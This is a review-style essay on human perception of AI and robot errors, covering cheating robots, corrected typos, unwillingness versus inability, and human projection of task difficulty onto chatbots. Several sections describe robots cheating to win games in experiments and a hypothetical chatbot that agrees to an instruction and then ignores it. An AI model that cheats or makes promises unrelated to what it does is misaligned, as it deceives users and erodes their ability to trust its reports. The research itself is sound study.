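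If puzzling errors do increase perceived mind, they should mostly affect perceived agency. In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (Waytz and Young, 2014), 224 people imagined working for a government agency and divided $100 million between task forces that would assess an enemy country's mental capacities. People whose job was to predict the country's next actions gave 65.6% of the money to task forces on agency, such as its capacity for planned actions, while people whose job was to form a friendly connection gave 59.5%. Both groups gave the rest to task forces on emotion and feelings. Countries differ greatly from chatbots, and the experiment measured what people wanted to know about, which may differ from what they would attribute. Still, it gives some reason to expect that a baffling error would make people wonder more about a machine's intentions than about its feelings.

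### Robots that cheat

Robots that cheat at games produce the clearest increases in perceived agency. Cheating is an unusual error because nothing has to malfunction, but it fits Honig and Oron-Gilad's broad definition of failure.

*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Short and colleagues (2010) in which people played rock-paper-scissors against a robot. The robot played fairly, announced that it had won rounds it had lost, or changed its hand gesture to win. Participants spoke more to the cheating robots, which the researchers took as a sign of perceived agency. Participants also attributed more agency to the robot that changed its gesture than to the one that announced the wrong result.

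Both robots took a round they had lost, so the outcome doesn't explain the difference. The difference may instead depend on how easily people can excuse each action as a mistake. A robot that announces the wrong winner could have misread the other player's hand. A switch from rock to scissors after the opponent has shown paper is much harder to explain, unless the robot noticed that it was losing and wanted to win.

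A follow-up by Litoiu and colleagues (2015) casts doubt on whether surprise alone makes a robot seem more like an agent. Their robot changed its gesture to win, to lose, or to turn a win or a loss into a tie. People were more likely to consider it an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition, although cheating to lose is at least as surprising. They may have responded to an obvious motive or, as Morewedge's results would suggest, to having lost. Neither explanation is complete, because turning a loss into a tie also benefits the robot and deprives the player of a win, yet it had a weaker effect.

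*Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) compared a cheating robot with a cheating person, using videos of the board game Battleship, in which players call out shots at ships they can't see. Each participant watched two videos of the same player. In one, the player followed the rules, and in the other, the player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. Of the 179 participants in the analysis, 87 watched a human and 92 watched Nao, a small humanoid robot. Participants rated the player from 1 to 7.

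| Rating | Robot, honest | Robot, cheating | Human, honest | Human, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.63 | 2.36 | 5.38 | 1.88 |
| Intentionality | 4.91 | 5.29 | 5.02 | 5.81 |
| Intelligence | 4.95 | 5.22 | 4.68 | 4.48 |

Averaged across human and robot players, cheating lowered ratings of trustworthiness from 5.50 to 2.12 and raised ratings of intentionality from 4.97 to 5.55. Intentionality rose less for the robot (0.38 points) than for the human (0.79). A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a standard error of about 0.17 for the robot's increase, so it is probably real but small. Cheating also made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the human slightly less so, perhaps because people didn't expect a robot to be capable of cheating.

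The large drop in trustworthiness comes partly from the measure, which averages ratings of fairness, honesty and trustworthiness. A robot that cheats is likely to score low on the first two. Intentionality was measured with a single question, which Ullman and colleagues thought might have confused people. The question could also have captured how deliberate the move looked. People tend to judge immoral acts as more intentional than neutral ones, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that participants came to see the robot as a different kind of thing.

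Yasuda and colleagues asked whether any breach of social norms would have the same effect. When someone puts a cup in the bin, the norm can explain the behaviour, but when someone litters, people look for an explanation in the person, such as laziness. By the same reasoning, a rude robot should seem to have more of a mind than a polite one.

Eighty people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a Nao robot that somebody controlled from another room. After its first two losses in rounds 11 to 20, the robot either cheated by changing its gesture to win, swore, told the player "you still suck at this game", or, in the control group, said that it needed to stretch its hand. Players showed visible emotion much more often in response to the cheating, swearing and insults than to the stretching, but they talked most to the robot that cheated. On average, players in the cheating group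 spoke 35% of their words in the rounds when the robot cheated, compared with 15% for the insults, 10% for the swearing and 7% for the stretching.

After the game, coders who didn't know each player's group read the players' written descriptions of the robot. Players in the cheating group described it as an agent, and as having beliefs, intentions or desires, significantly more often than the control group did. The groups with the swearing and insulting robots didn't differ significantly from the control group. None of the violations significantly affected whether players described the robot as having emotions.

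The comparison between cheating and the other two violations wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that cheating is special. With 20 people per group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect of swearing or insults. The robot also used the same words both times, which Yasuda and colleagues thought might have made it seem more robotic. If so, the repetition may have offset some of the effect of the rudeness.

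### Mistakes that a machine corrects

Harmless mistakes can also make a machine seem more human, though apparently only if it corrects them. *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied typing errors in chats that resembled customer service. In one experiment, a scripted chat agent asked 518 people personal questions. One version of the agent spelled everything correctly, another misspelled two words (such as "helo" for "help"), and a third made the same errors and then sent the correct spelling.

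People rated how human the agent seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.45 with no errors, 3.50 with uncorrected errors and 4.07 with corrected ones, so uncorrected errors made almost no difference. Bluvstein and colleagues argue that a correction suggests a mind that monitors the conversation and cares about the impression it makes. A correction also draws attention to the error. Of the 173 people who saw uncorrected errors, 66 failed a question about them, compared with 23 of 156 in the corrected group. But the results stayed the same when the researchers excluded people who failed, so noticing an error doesn't seem to be enough to make the agent seem more human.

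This effect contradicts what people expect. In a pilot survey of 403 people, only 18% could think of a situation in which typing errors might help.

The experiment doesn't show what people were inferring, because they didn't know whether the agent was a person. People often hit the wrong key when they type, so a corrected error may have persuaded some of them that a human was typing. In another experiment, some of the 386 participants were told that the agent was a chatbot. Among them, a corrected error raised its humanness rating from 2.53 to 3.25. Among those given no information, the rating rose from 3.14 to 4.97. Knowing that the agent was a chatbot therefore reduced the effect to about 40% of its size, and even with the correction, the chatbot was rated in the less human half of the scale.

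Humanness is also an imprecise measure of perceived mind. The questions covered both understanding (whether the agent would get a joke) and bodily feeling (whether it ever got tired), so a higher score could mean that people saw more agency, more experience, or just a more natural style.

Experiments with faulty robots have the same difficulty. Salem and colleagues (2013) found that people considered a robot more humanlike and likeable when its gestures didn't match its instructions than when it only spoke, although participants did worse at the task. That comparison can't separate the effect of mismatched gestures from the effect of gesturing at all. Mirnig and colleagues (2017) found that people liked a faulty robot better than a flawless one but didn't rate it as significantly more humanlike or intelligent.

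### Inability and unwillingness

A robot that cheats and a robot that freezes have both failed, but only the cheating suggests that the robot could have done otherwise. *The impact of intelligent robot service failures on customer responses* (Gong, Li and Zhang, 2025), a review of service robots, argues that technical failures lower perceived agency because customers see a robot that can't control the situation or adapt to it. It adds that people treat a lack of capacity as uncontrollable and a lack of effort as controllable. The review presents no new experiments, but this distinction explains much of the conflict between the two views.

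A machine that freezes or gets stuck in a loop seems unable to do its task, and people can explain the failure by something it lacks, such as a working sensor or a rare fact. A machine that changes its gesture to win a game seems unwilling to lose. Explaining its behavior this way attributes a preference to it, because being unwilling to do one thing means preferring another. Someone who calls a machine stubborn has therefore already taken the intentional stance, which means treating it as having beliefs and desires.

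People don't always agree on which of the two they are seeing. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before and after the first video, participants bet money either on the robot's success or on a coin toss and stated their confidence, which gave a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). Some of them saw the robot fail in one of five ways:

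| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

Some participants who saw the robot put the marker in the mug thought it had disobeyed rather than been unable to do the task. A mug is a sensible place for a marker and the robot handled the marker well, so the only thing wrong with the action was that nobody had asked for it. But when the robot pushed the bottle around, it showed no sign of any other goal.

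The study shows only that some people interpret a robot's mistake this way. Violette and colleagues don't report how many did, and they measured expected reliability, not perceived mind. The evidence that the five failures differed at all was weak after correction for multiple tests. Of the people who saw the thermos go in the bin, 42% thought the robot had succeeded, which helps explain why that mistake did no damage.

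Violette and colleagues suggest that people may now assume robots understand instructions because they are used to capable language systems. If so, better language skills could lead people to attribute more failures to follow instructions to unwillingness. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to stop ending its replies with a question. The chatbot accurately restates the request in its own words, agrees to it, and ends the next reply with a question. With an older program, the user would probably assume that it hadn't understood. That explanation is less convincing after an accurate restatement, so the user may think the chatbot is being stubborn, or may conclude that its promises are unrelated to what it does. The same ambiguity arises, with more at stake, when a deployed agent ignores an instruction.

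How an AI system responds to an error can matter as much as the error itself. An agent that runs a failed command twice, writes that this approach isn't working and tries another seems to be keeping track of a goal, while one that runs the same command nine times doesn't, even though both started the same way. If Bluvstein's findings on spelling carry over to more serious mistakes, the first agent might even seem to have more of a mind than one that never failed. An apology alone may not have this effect, since a chatbot can apologise and then make the same mistake again.

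### Loops of self-criticism

A model stuck in a loop can also seem to have a mind if the words it repeats are emotional. In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted examples in which the model failed at a coding task and then criticised itself over and over, in one case calling itself a disgrace dozens of times. Some readers took this for distress, while others found it funny. Google attributed it to a looping bug.

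The content of the loop probably shaped how people reacted, since repetition alone should have made this failure seem about as mindless as a failure can. A chatbot that recommends a pharmacist sixty times sounds broken, but a person in despair might well repeat the same self-reproach, so here the repetition could strengthen the impression of a mind. The ordinary mechanism of loops can account for the repetition, but a reader who sees only the text cannot tell what caused it.

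The episode is weak evidence of how people perceive minds. Users posted the examples they found strange or amusing, nobody asked a representative group of readers to rate the model's agency or experience, and it is hard to tell worried comments from jokes. The swearing robot also reacted to failure with what sounded like frustration, but Yasuda and colleagues found no significant effect on perceived emotion. It amused players more often than the cheating robot did.

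Two short, identical outbursts may be too little to suggest a feeling, and a long passage of self-criticism about a particular failed task may be more convincing. People may also differ in their reactions to emotional language, as they did in the earlier survey about conversations with language models. If errors of this kind make a machine seem to have more of a mind, they should do so mainly by increasing its perceived experience, whereas cheating seems to increase its perceived agency.

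### An experiment that would decide between the views

Since the two views differ most on erratic errors, an experiment could vary how predictable a system's errors are while keeping their number the same. Participants would watch an AI assistant book 20 appointments from written requests. One version would get them all right. Another would get six wrong, always by booking weekend appointments a day late. A third would also get six wrong, but in no discernible pattern, and would sometimes book identical requests differently. All participants would know the assistant was an AI system, and no version would correct itself or use emotional language.

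Before each booking, participants would guess what the assistant was going to do. Half of them, chosen at random, would receive money for each correct guess, as in Waytz's study. At the end, everyone would answer Ladak's questions about agency and experience and say whether the assistant had seemed unable or unwilling to follow instructions.

If people judge minds by looking for stable and sensible behaviour, they should give the erratic assistant the lowest agency ratings whether or not they are paid. If they attribute minds to explain what puzzles them, they should rate its agency higher than that of the assistant that fails on weekends, and paying them should widen the gap because the next booking would matter more to them. Their guesses would show who had worked out the weekend rule, since the weekend errors would also puzzle anyone who hadn't.

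The experiment would need far more people than the robot studies had. If agency ratings have a standard deviation of about 25 points out of 100, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups would require roughly 400 people per group. Detecting that payment widens a gap by 5 points would require nearly 800 per group.

Alternatively, the two faulty assistants might get similar agency ratings, with higher ratings coming mainly from people who thought the assistant was unwilling. An assistant gains nothing by misplacing a dental appointment, so its erratic errors might puzzle people without suggesting a motive, much as the robot that cheated to lose did.

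## Reading AI errors as if a person had made them

When an AI assistant misplaces a dental appointment, its user may form no theory about its motives but will still judge how competent it is. A third view holds that people make this judgment by interpreting the mistake as they would if a person had made it. If a new bookkeeper can't add three small numbers, most people wouldn't trust her with a tax return. People apply the same reasoning to a chatbot, even though its ability to add the numbers may have little to do with its ability to prepare the return.

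Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection, the assumption that tasks that are hard for people, or look similar to them, are also hard for an AI system, or look similar to it. In an interview in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux says that it makes people overreact both to successes on hard tasks and to mistakes on easy ones. This claim is about how people perceive an AI system's ability. They can judge a chatbot by what people find difficult without believing that it plans or feels anything, and Dreyfuss and Raux didn't ask them whether they believed that.

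### Why an easy failure counts for more

Dreyfuss and Raux base their account of projection on two assumptions. One is that people generally judge ability as if everyone who attempts a task has a single level of ability and every task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success then rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Examiners use models of this kind, known as item response theory, to score standardised tests.

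Difficulty also affects how much a result reveals. As tasks get harder, able people's success rate falls more slowly than weak people's, so passing a hard task is better evidence of high ability than passing an easy one. As tasks get easier, able people almost stop failing while weak people still fail fairly often, so failing an easy task is better evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. (The paper prints its inequality for failures the wrong way round, but its predictions depend on this version.)

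The other assumption is the projection itself:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

λ ranges from 0, when a person knows what is hard for the AI, to 1, when they use human difficulty instead. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula by assuming that the person is unsure what is hard for the AI. The person starts with human difficulty as a best guess, gets noisy evidence about what is hard for the AI, and weights the two by their reliability. The noisier the evidence, the closer λ is to 1, so projection should shrink as people get clearer evidence about a particular system.

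Here is an invented example. Someone is trying out an AI system and thinks it equally likely to have high or low ability. They expect these success rates:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 95% | 60% |
| Low ability | 60% | 20% |

Suppose the system fails an easy task. A high-ability system would do that 5% of the time and a low-ability one 40% of the time, or eight times as often. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system has high ability drops from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. On a hard task, the failure rates are 40% and 80%, so the low-ability system is only twice as likely to fail, and a failure lowers the probability from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.80), or 33%. A success raises the probability more when the task is hard, to 75% compared with 61% for an easy task.

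Suppose instead that how hard a task is for people has no bearing on whether this system passes it. With high ability it would pass 80% of all tasks, and with low ability 40%. Any failure should then lower the probability of high ability to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60), or 25%, and any success should raise it to 67%. Someone who projects human difficulty onto the system therefore reacts too strongly when it fails an easy task and too weakly when it fails a hard one.

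Someone who reads an AI's errors as if a person had made them will also misjudge how it will perform next. After seeing it fail an easy task, they expect it to pass about 24% of hard tasks and 64% of easy ones, when the correct figure is 50% for both. A single failure can therefore leave them trusting the system too little for hard work and too much for easy work.

Even among people, failing an easy task isn't always stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. If high-ability people failed easy tasks 10% of the time and low-ability people 20%, an easy failure would lower the probability of high ability to 33%, exactly as a hard failure does in the example. The argument holds only for easy tasks that competent people almost never get wrong. Adding three small numbers is probably such a task, but typing a message without a slip probably isn't, which may be why misspellings did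 so little damage in the customer-service chats.

Assuming that an AI system has a single level of ability can also mislead, because a system can be excellent at one kind of task and poor at another. People seem to make this assumption. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants overestimated AI agents and treated them as one unified intelligence, even after seeing evidence against this.

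### Predicting ChatGPT's maths results

To test whether people project human difficulty onto AI, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which human difficulty would be a poor guide to the AI's performance. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. Human difficulty explained 0.2% of the variation in its results.

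The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 people to predict those of a randomly chosen human. For each of ten problems, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had answered correctly, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Expectations of ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest. People overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, as in the invented example.

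Expectations of the human fell about twice as steeply. Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation is that participants may have been thinking of ChatGPT as a good maths student, who finds the same problems hard as everyone else but gets more of them right. Among the most optimistic tenth of the people judging a human, the slope was almost the same as for ChatGPT (0.35 percentage points per point of difficulty, compared with 0.32). The overall difference in slopes therefore doesn't have to mean that people only half project human difficulty onto ChatGPT.

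The next test, of how people react to errors, used slightly different samples of 231 and 809 people. Participants estimated the chance of success on one hard problem, saw whether ChatGPT or the human had solved a different problem, and then revised their estimate. The second problem was one that either few or most people get wrong.

The results went in the predicted direction, although the effect of easy failures was modest. According to the published regression, failing an easy problem lowered expectations of ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one, compared with a difference of about 11 points for a human. Solving a hard problem raised expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the idea that people are impressed by hard successes than to the idea that they judge easy failures harshly.

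Part of the gap may come from the study's design. All the problems in the final prediction were hard, and people may generalise more between problems that resemble each other. That would make success on a hard problem seem more relevant and failure on an easy one less relevant. Dreyfuss and Raux offer this as one possible explanation, but they didn't test it by including easy problems in the final prediction.

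### All-or-nothing adoption

Watching a system for a while need not correct the errors that projection causes. Dreyfuss and Raux show this mathematically for people who project fully and keep doing so. For example, a manager who uses AI for one of two kinds of task sees how well it does, infers its overall ability, and concludes that it is either better than her staff at both kinds or worse at both. Using it for only one kind is therefore never a stable choice, even when it is the most profitable one. Not using AI at all is always stable, because she then sees nothing that would change her mind.

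In the accompanying experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI system, and after each decision saw whether the one they chose had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the grade-school problems to humans and the high-school problems to the AI.

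Dreyfuss and Raux expected that a humanlike presentation would increase projection. To test this, they showed one group "Morgan", an AI with a humanlike logo whose answers appeared as if somebody were typing them. They presented the same AI to the other group as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% of 59 participants gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% of 58 in the black box group. Fewer participants made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

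Those percentages amount to about 20 people against 9, which would be weak evidence alone. But in an earlier sample of 309 people, full adoption was also less common with the black box. That sample did not show more people making the best choice, apparently because many misjudged which problems humans found harder. The researchers therefore labelled the problems by school level in the second sample. Only that smaller sample supports the finding that a black-box framing improves decisions.

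The black-box framing also made people expect less of the AI from the start, which could reduce adoption without any change in projection. But the difference in full adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for these initial expectations. The name, logo, typing effect and wording all changed together, so it is still hard to say which part of the presentation mattered.

Overtrust also did fairly little harm in this setup. People could expect 13.2 correct answers if they gave all 20 of the final problems to the AI and only 10.1 if they gave them all to humans, compared with 14.4 for the best choice. If an AI system is much better than people at hard tasks and slightly worse at easy ones, rejecting it after it fails an easy one loses far more correct answers than using it for everything.

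### Equally useless answers

People can also project human judgments of similarity onto AI. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a user's question to the closest one in a stock of prepared questions and shows its human-checked answer. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. For example, two parents asked, in different words, which car seat brand to buy. One got advice on where in the car to install a seat, and the other got a discussion of baby food brands.

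Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have misheard the question the first way. The researchers had parents rate real exchanges on usefulness and on how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question as Dewey had. They then picked five pairs of failures that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable they seemed.

In the main experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three useful answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones, which were less reasonable failures for one group than for the other. The group that saw the less reasonable failures lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the other group did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, everyone could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the more reasonable failures, 49% chose Dewey and 3.3% (about 15 people)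 used it in the next three weeks. Among those who had seen the less reasonable ones, 39% chose Dewey and 1.3% (about 6 people) used it.

This experiment is the best evidence that how strange an error would be for a person affects what people do as well as what they say. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the participants' reaction was misguided because Dewey is accurate overall, but this is less clear, since the participants had seen only five of its answers. Chatbots that often confuse car seats with baby food might well give worse answers elsewhere too. Checking that would require comparing many chatbots, and the experiment included only one.

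Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. A typical user knows very little about how a system works or what data its developers trained it on, and how hard a task is for humans at least gives them a starting point for predicting how the system will perform. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the false inferences, but might give up on a useful system before making enough observations to judge it.

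Raux also suggests in the interview that developers could account for these reactions in training by giving extra weight to the mistakes that most damage trust. That would presumably make chatbots more pleasant to use, but it could leave in harmful mistakes that don't put users off.

### How well human difficulty predicts AI success

Projection misleads people only to the extent that what is hard for AI differs from what is hard for humans. The maths experiments used a model that is now more than three years old, and newer evidence on this difference is mixed.

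*The Shared Word* (2026) compared language models with people on Dutch word puzzles. The models were generally more accurate on items that more of the three human judges got right. One mid-sized model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 18% of the items that all three judges missed and 47% of those that all three got right, so how hard people found an item was a useful guide to how that model would do. But OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the items that all three missed, so anyone who expected it to fail on those items would usually have been wrong.

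*SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models could predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, gives more support to projection. The models did better on questions that human experts considered easier, but their own confidence didn't separate their right answers from their wrong ones. A scientist's view of how hard a question was would therefore have been a better guide to whether to believe a prediction than the model's stated confidence.

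The relationship between what people find hard and what models find hard may weaken when models reason for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used the internal activity of GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, to predict whether it would solve competition maths problems. As the model's reasoning effort increased, the problems that looked hard for it became less and less like the ones students found hard. Models also still fail on isolated easy questions. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), GPT-4o often answered "torch" to a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people correctly answered with "lantern".

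These studies cover different tasks, so they don't establish a trend. They do suggest that projection is often a reasonable rule of thumb for the average task, but is least reliable when a strong model works on a task people find very hard.

People may also fail to notice when human behaviour is a poor guide to what an AI will do. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, had 119 students play a video game in which they landed a spacecraft between two flags. The students then watched the beginnings of landings by a human and by an AI system and guessed whether each would succeed. The two were about equally good at landing, but the human usually steadied the craft above the target first, while the AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground towards them.

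When the students knew who was flying, they correctly predicted 66% of the human's failures but only 54% of the AI's, barely better than chance. They also did worse on the AI's successes, yet they believed they had predicted both pilots about equally well. The results were similar when they didn't know who was flying, so the AI's unfamiliar style probably mattered more than any belief about AI. The study shows that people can be worse at anticipating a machine's failures than a person's without realising it. The students may have been projecting, but the AI's landings could also have been harder for anyone to predict.

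### When a better model does worse

In the maths experiments, researchers specified in advance which feature of a task people would use. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, instead collected people's inferences and tried to learn the pattern from the data. Their "human generalization function" is the rule that takes one answer a person has seen from a model and returns that person's belief about how the model will do on another question.

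Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, including law, physics and logic puzzles. In a pilot, most random pairs of questions produced no change in the estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to produce one. They collected 18,972 examples.

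A small language model called BERT could predict fairly well which of those pairs changed people's beliefs (an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On average, it gave a 46% probability of a belief change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colours would do little to change people's expectations for a difficult chemistry question, while a wrong answer would be more likely to change them. We would expect this from projection, though Vafa and colleagues warn that such interpretations of individual examples don't hold universally.

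More surprisingly, the paper argues that improving a model can make it less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries both correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. She sees that the second can do multivariable calculus, so she gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong.

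The second model can answer every question the first can. Even so, it gets 33% of the questions the user gives it wrong, while the first makes no errors on the questions she gives it. She is worse off with the better model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, as might be the case in medicine or tax. The errors arise because she generalised too far from the model's success on a hard question.

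To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them against the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When users would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% confident in it, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

The reversal comes from a small difference between the models. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would have doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong, which was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca across 500 sampled pairs of questions. The researchers also scaled the score separately for each model, so GPT-4 got no credit for making fewer mistakes. By this measure, people would have been about equally overconfident in all eight models' wrong answers. Nobody in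 the study delegated anything, because the researchers calculated delegation from predicted beliefs.

The study tested models from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 2, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current ones. It would be well worth repeating, because people could now be misled either more or less often. Stronger models succeed at more hard tasks, which gives people more successes to generalise from, but they also fail at fewer of the tasks people expect them to handle.

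More recently, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) did find a similar problem with preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, people made decisions involving risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also leaned towards the person's own choice, about as strongly as when people predicted one another's choices.

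In their theoretical model, a better-aligned AI can leave such users worse off, because they then delegate decisions that they should still make themselves. He and colleagues also found no sign that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices better. This counts somewhat against the idea that projection comes from ignorance and fades with evidence, although everyday use may give people little evidence about how a chatbot would choose between two lotteries.

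### Strange errors that cost nothing extra

If people judge AI errors by human standards, a tool that fails at easy tasks should lose more users than one that fails at hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), with 577 US adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written descriptions. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest, such as three boxes in a row, or the most complex.

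Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing they would earn $0.50 each time it produced the right diagram. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, it makes sense to bid what the chance is worth. Someone who thinks the tool will succeed 60% of the time, and who doesn't mind risk or effort, should bid $0.30.

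The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen failures on easy tasks bid $0.23 on average and people who had seen failures on hard tasks bid $0.25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This challenges human projection but doesn't refute it. With a standard error of about one cent, the data are compatible with easy failures lowering bids by up to roughly three cents more, which is as much as two additional errors lowered them. Bids were also only weakly sensitive to the tool's performance. Between the groups with one error and five errors, the tool's visible success rate fell by 40 percentage points, from 90% to 50%, but bids fell by only 6 cents, which is how much the idealised bidder would lower a bid for a 12-point fall.

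Another measure in the same experiment did support projection. Participants rated how much AI helps them get things done, before and after the tasks, and easy failures lowered their ratings more than hard ones did (p = 0.036, one-sided test). Easy failures also appeared to reduce bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. In the group that saw five easy failures, these people bid about nine cents less than those who read or watch something about AI at least weekly. Anthis and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

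To explain the bids, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between alignment and clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about that pattern. A calculator is nothing like a person, since it does arithmetic perfectly and can't hold a conversation, but everyone knows what it can do. So users may be comfortable with strange failures once they know when to expect them. Alignment helps mainly because users need fewer observations to understand a tool that behaves as they expected.

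In the diagram experiment, both patterns were about equally clear. The tasks appeared in rough order of difficulty, so all the failures came together at one end, and participants saw a summary afterwards. In the maths experiment, people saw a single result and had to guess the rest. The two findings can both be right. Ten results in a row are much less noisy evidence than one about which tasks are hard for the tool, so in the projection formula λ should be lower and human difficulty should matter less.

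Clarity could also explain the reaction to Dewey. A parent who sees a question about car seats get an answer about baby food cannot tell which of her own questions will go wrong. The adoption experiment fits this explanation less well. Colours and labels separated the two kinds of problem and participants had 60 chances to learn, but a third of those who worked with Morgan still gave it every problem. Success rates that people have to tally themselves may be less clear than five failures in a row.

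The studies also differ in more mundane ways. Most adults can manage a diagram with either three or seven boxes, whereas about 9% of people failed the easy maths problems and about 77% failed the hard ones that ChatGPT got wrong. A smaller gap in difficulty should produce a smaller effect. The main comparison also averages bids on easy and hard diagrams. People who had worked out that the tool failed at simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes would partly cancel out.

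Participants in the later study also had about two more years to hear that AI fails in odd places. The result for people who follow little AI news fits this explanation, but He and colleagues' finding that experience made no difference fits it poorly. Anthis and colleagues propose a better test, which would vary the difficulty of the failed tasks independently of how visible the pattern of failures is. For example, the tool might fail whenever a label contains an unusual character, or at random. They expect a hidden pattern to reduce reliance more than a strange one.

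### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Psychologists studied how people react to machine errors well before chatbots were common. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported what they called algorithm aversion. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recounts that people were especially reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Anthis and colleagues describe algorithm aversion as punishing a tool more harshly than a human adviser for a minor mistake. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Under some conditions, people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human's, especially when the algorithm seemed competent or the task seemed objective.

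Aversion and projection are easy to confuse because both can make people abandon a good system after an error. In projection, people treat a machine's error like a human's, while in aversion they treat it as worse. An experiment on aversion therefore needs to compare the machine with a human who makes the same mistakes. Neither the Dewey experiment nor the diagram experiment made this comparison, so neither can show that people judge machines more harshly.

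Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could explain some of the conflicting results. People would think a system brilliant if they first saw it succeed at something hard, and hopeless if they first saw it fail at something easy, whatever their general attitude to algorithms. High expectations might contribute too. In the maths experiment, 43% of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of those for a human. Someone who is certain that a computer can't get a sum wrong has more confidence to lose when it does. Both explanations are plausible, but Dreyfuss and Raux didn't test either one on the older experiments.

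A newer experiment does hold the mistakes constant. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Some people thought the outcomes were stock market predictions by an AI model, others thought they were predictions by a human forecaster, and others thought they were rolls of dice.

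Herold and colleagues found that past results influenced people's expectations most when they came from a human, less when they came from AI, and least when they came from dice. After a run of one kind of outcome, people reacted similarly to AI and humans, but with dice they strongly expected the run to reverse. The researchers conclude that people see AI as quasi-human.

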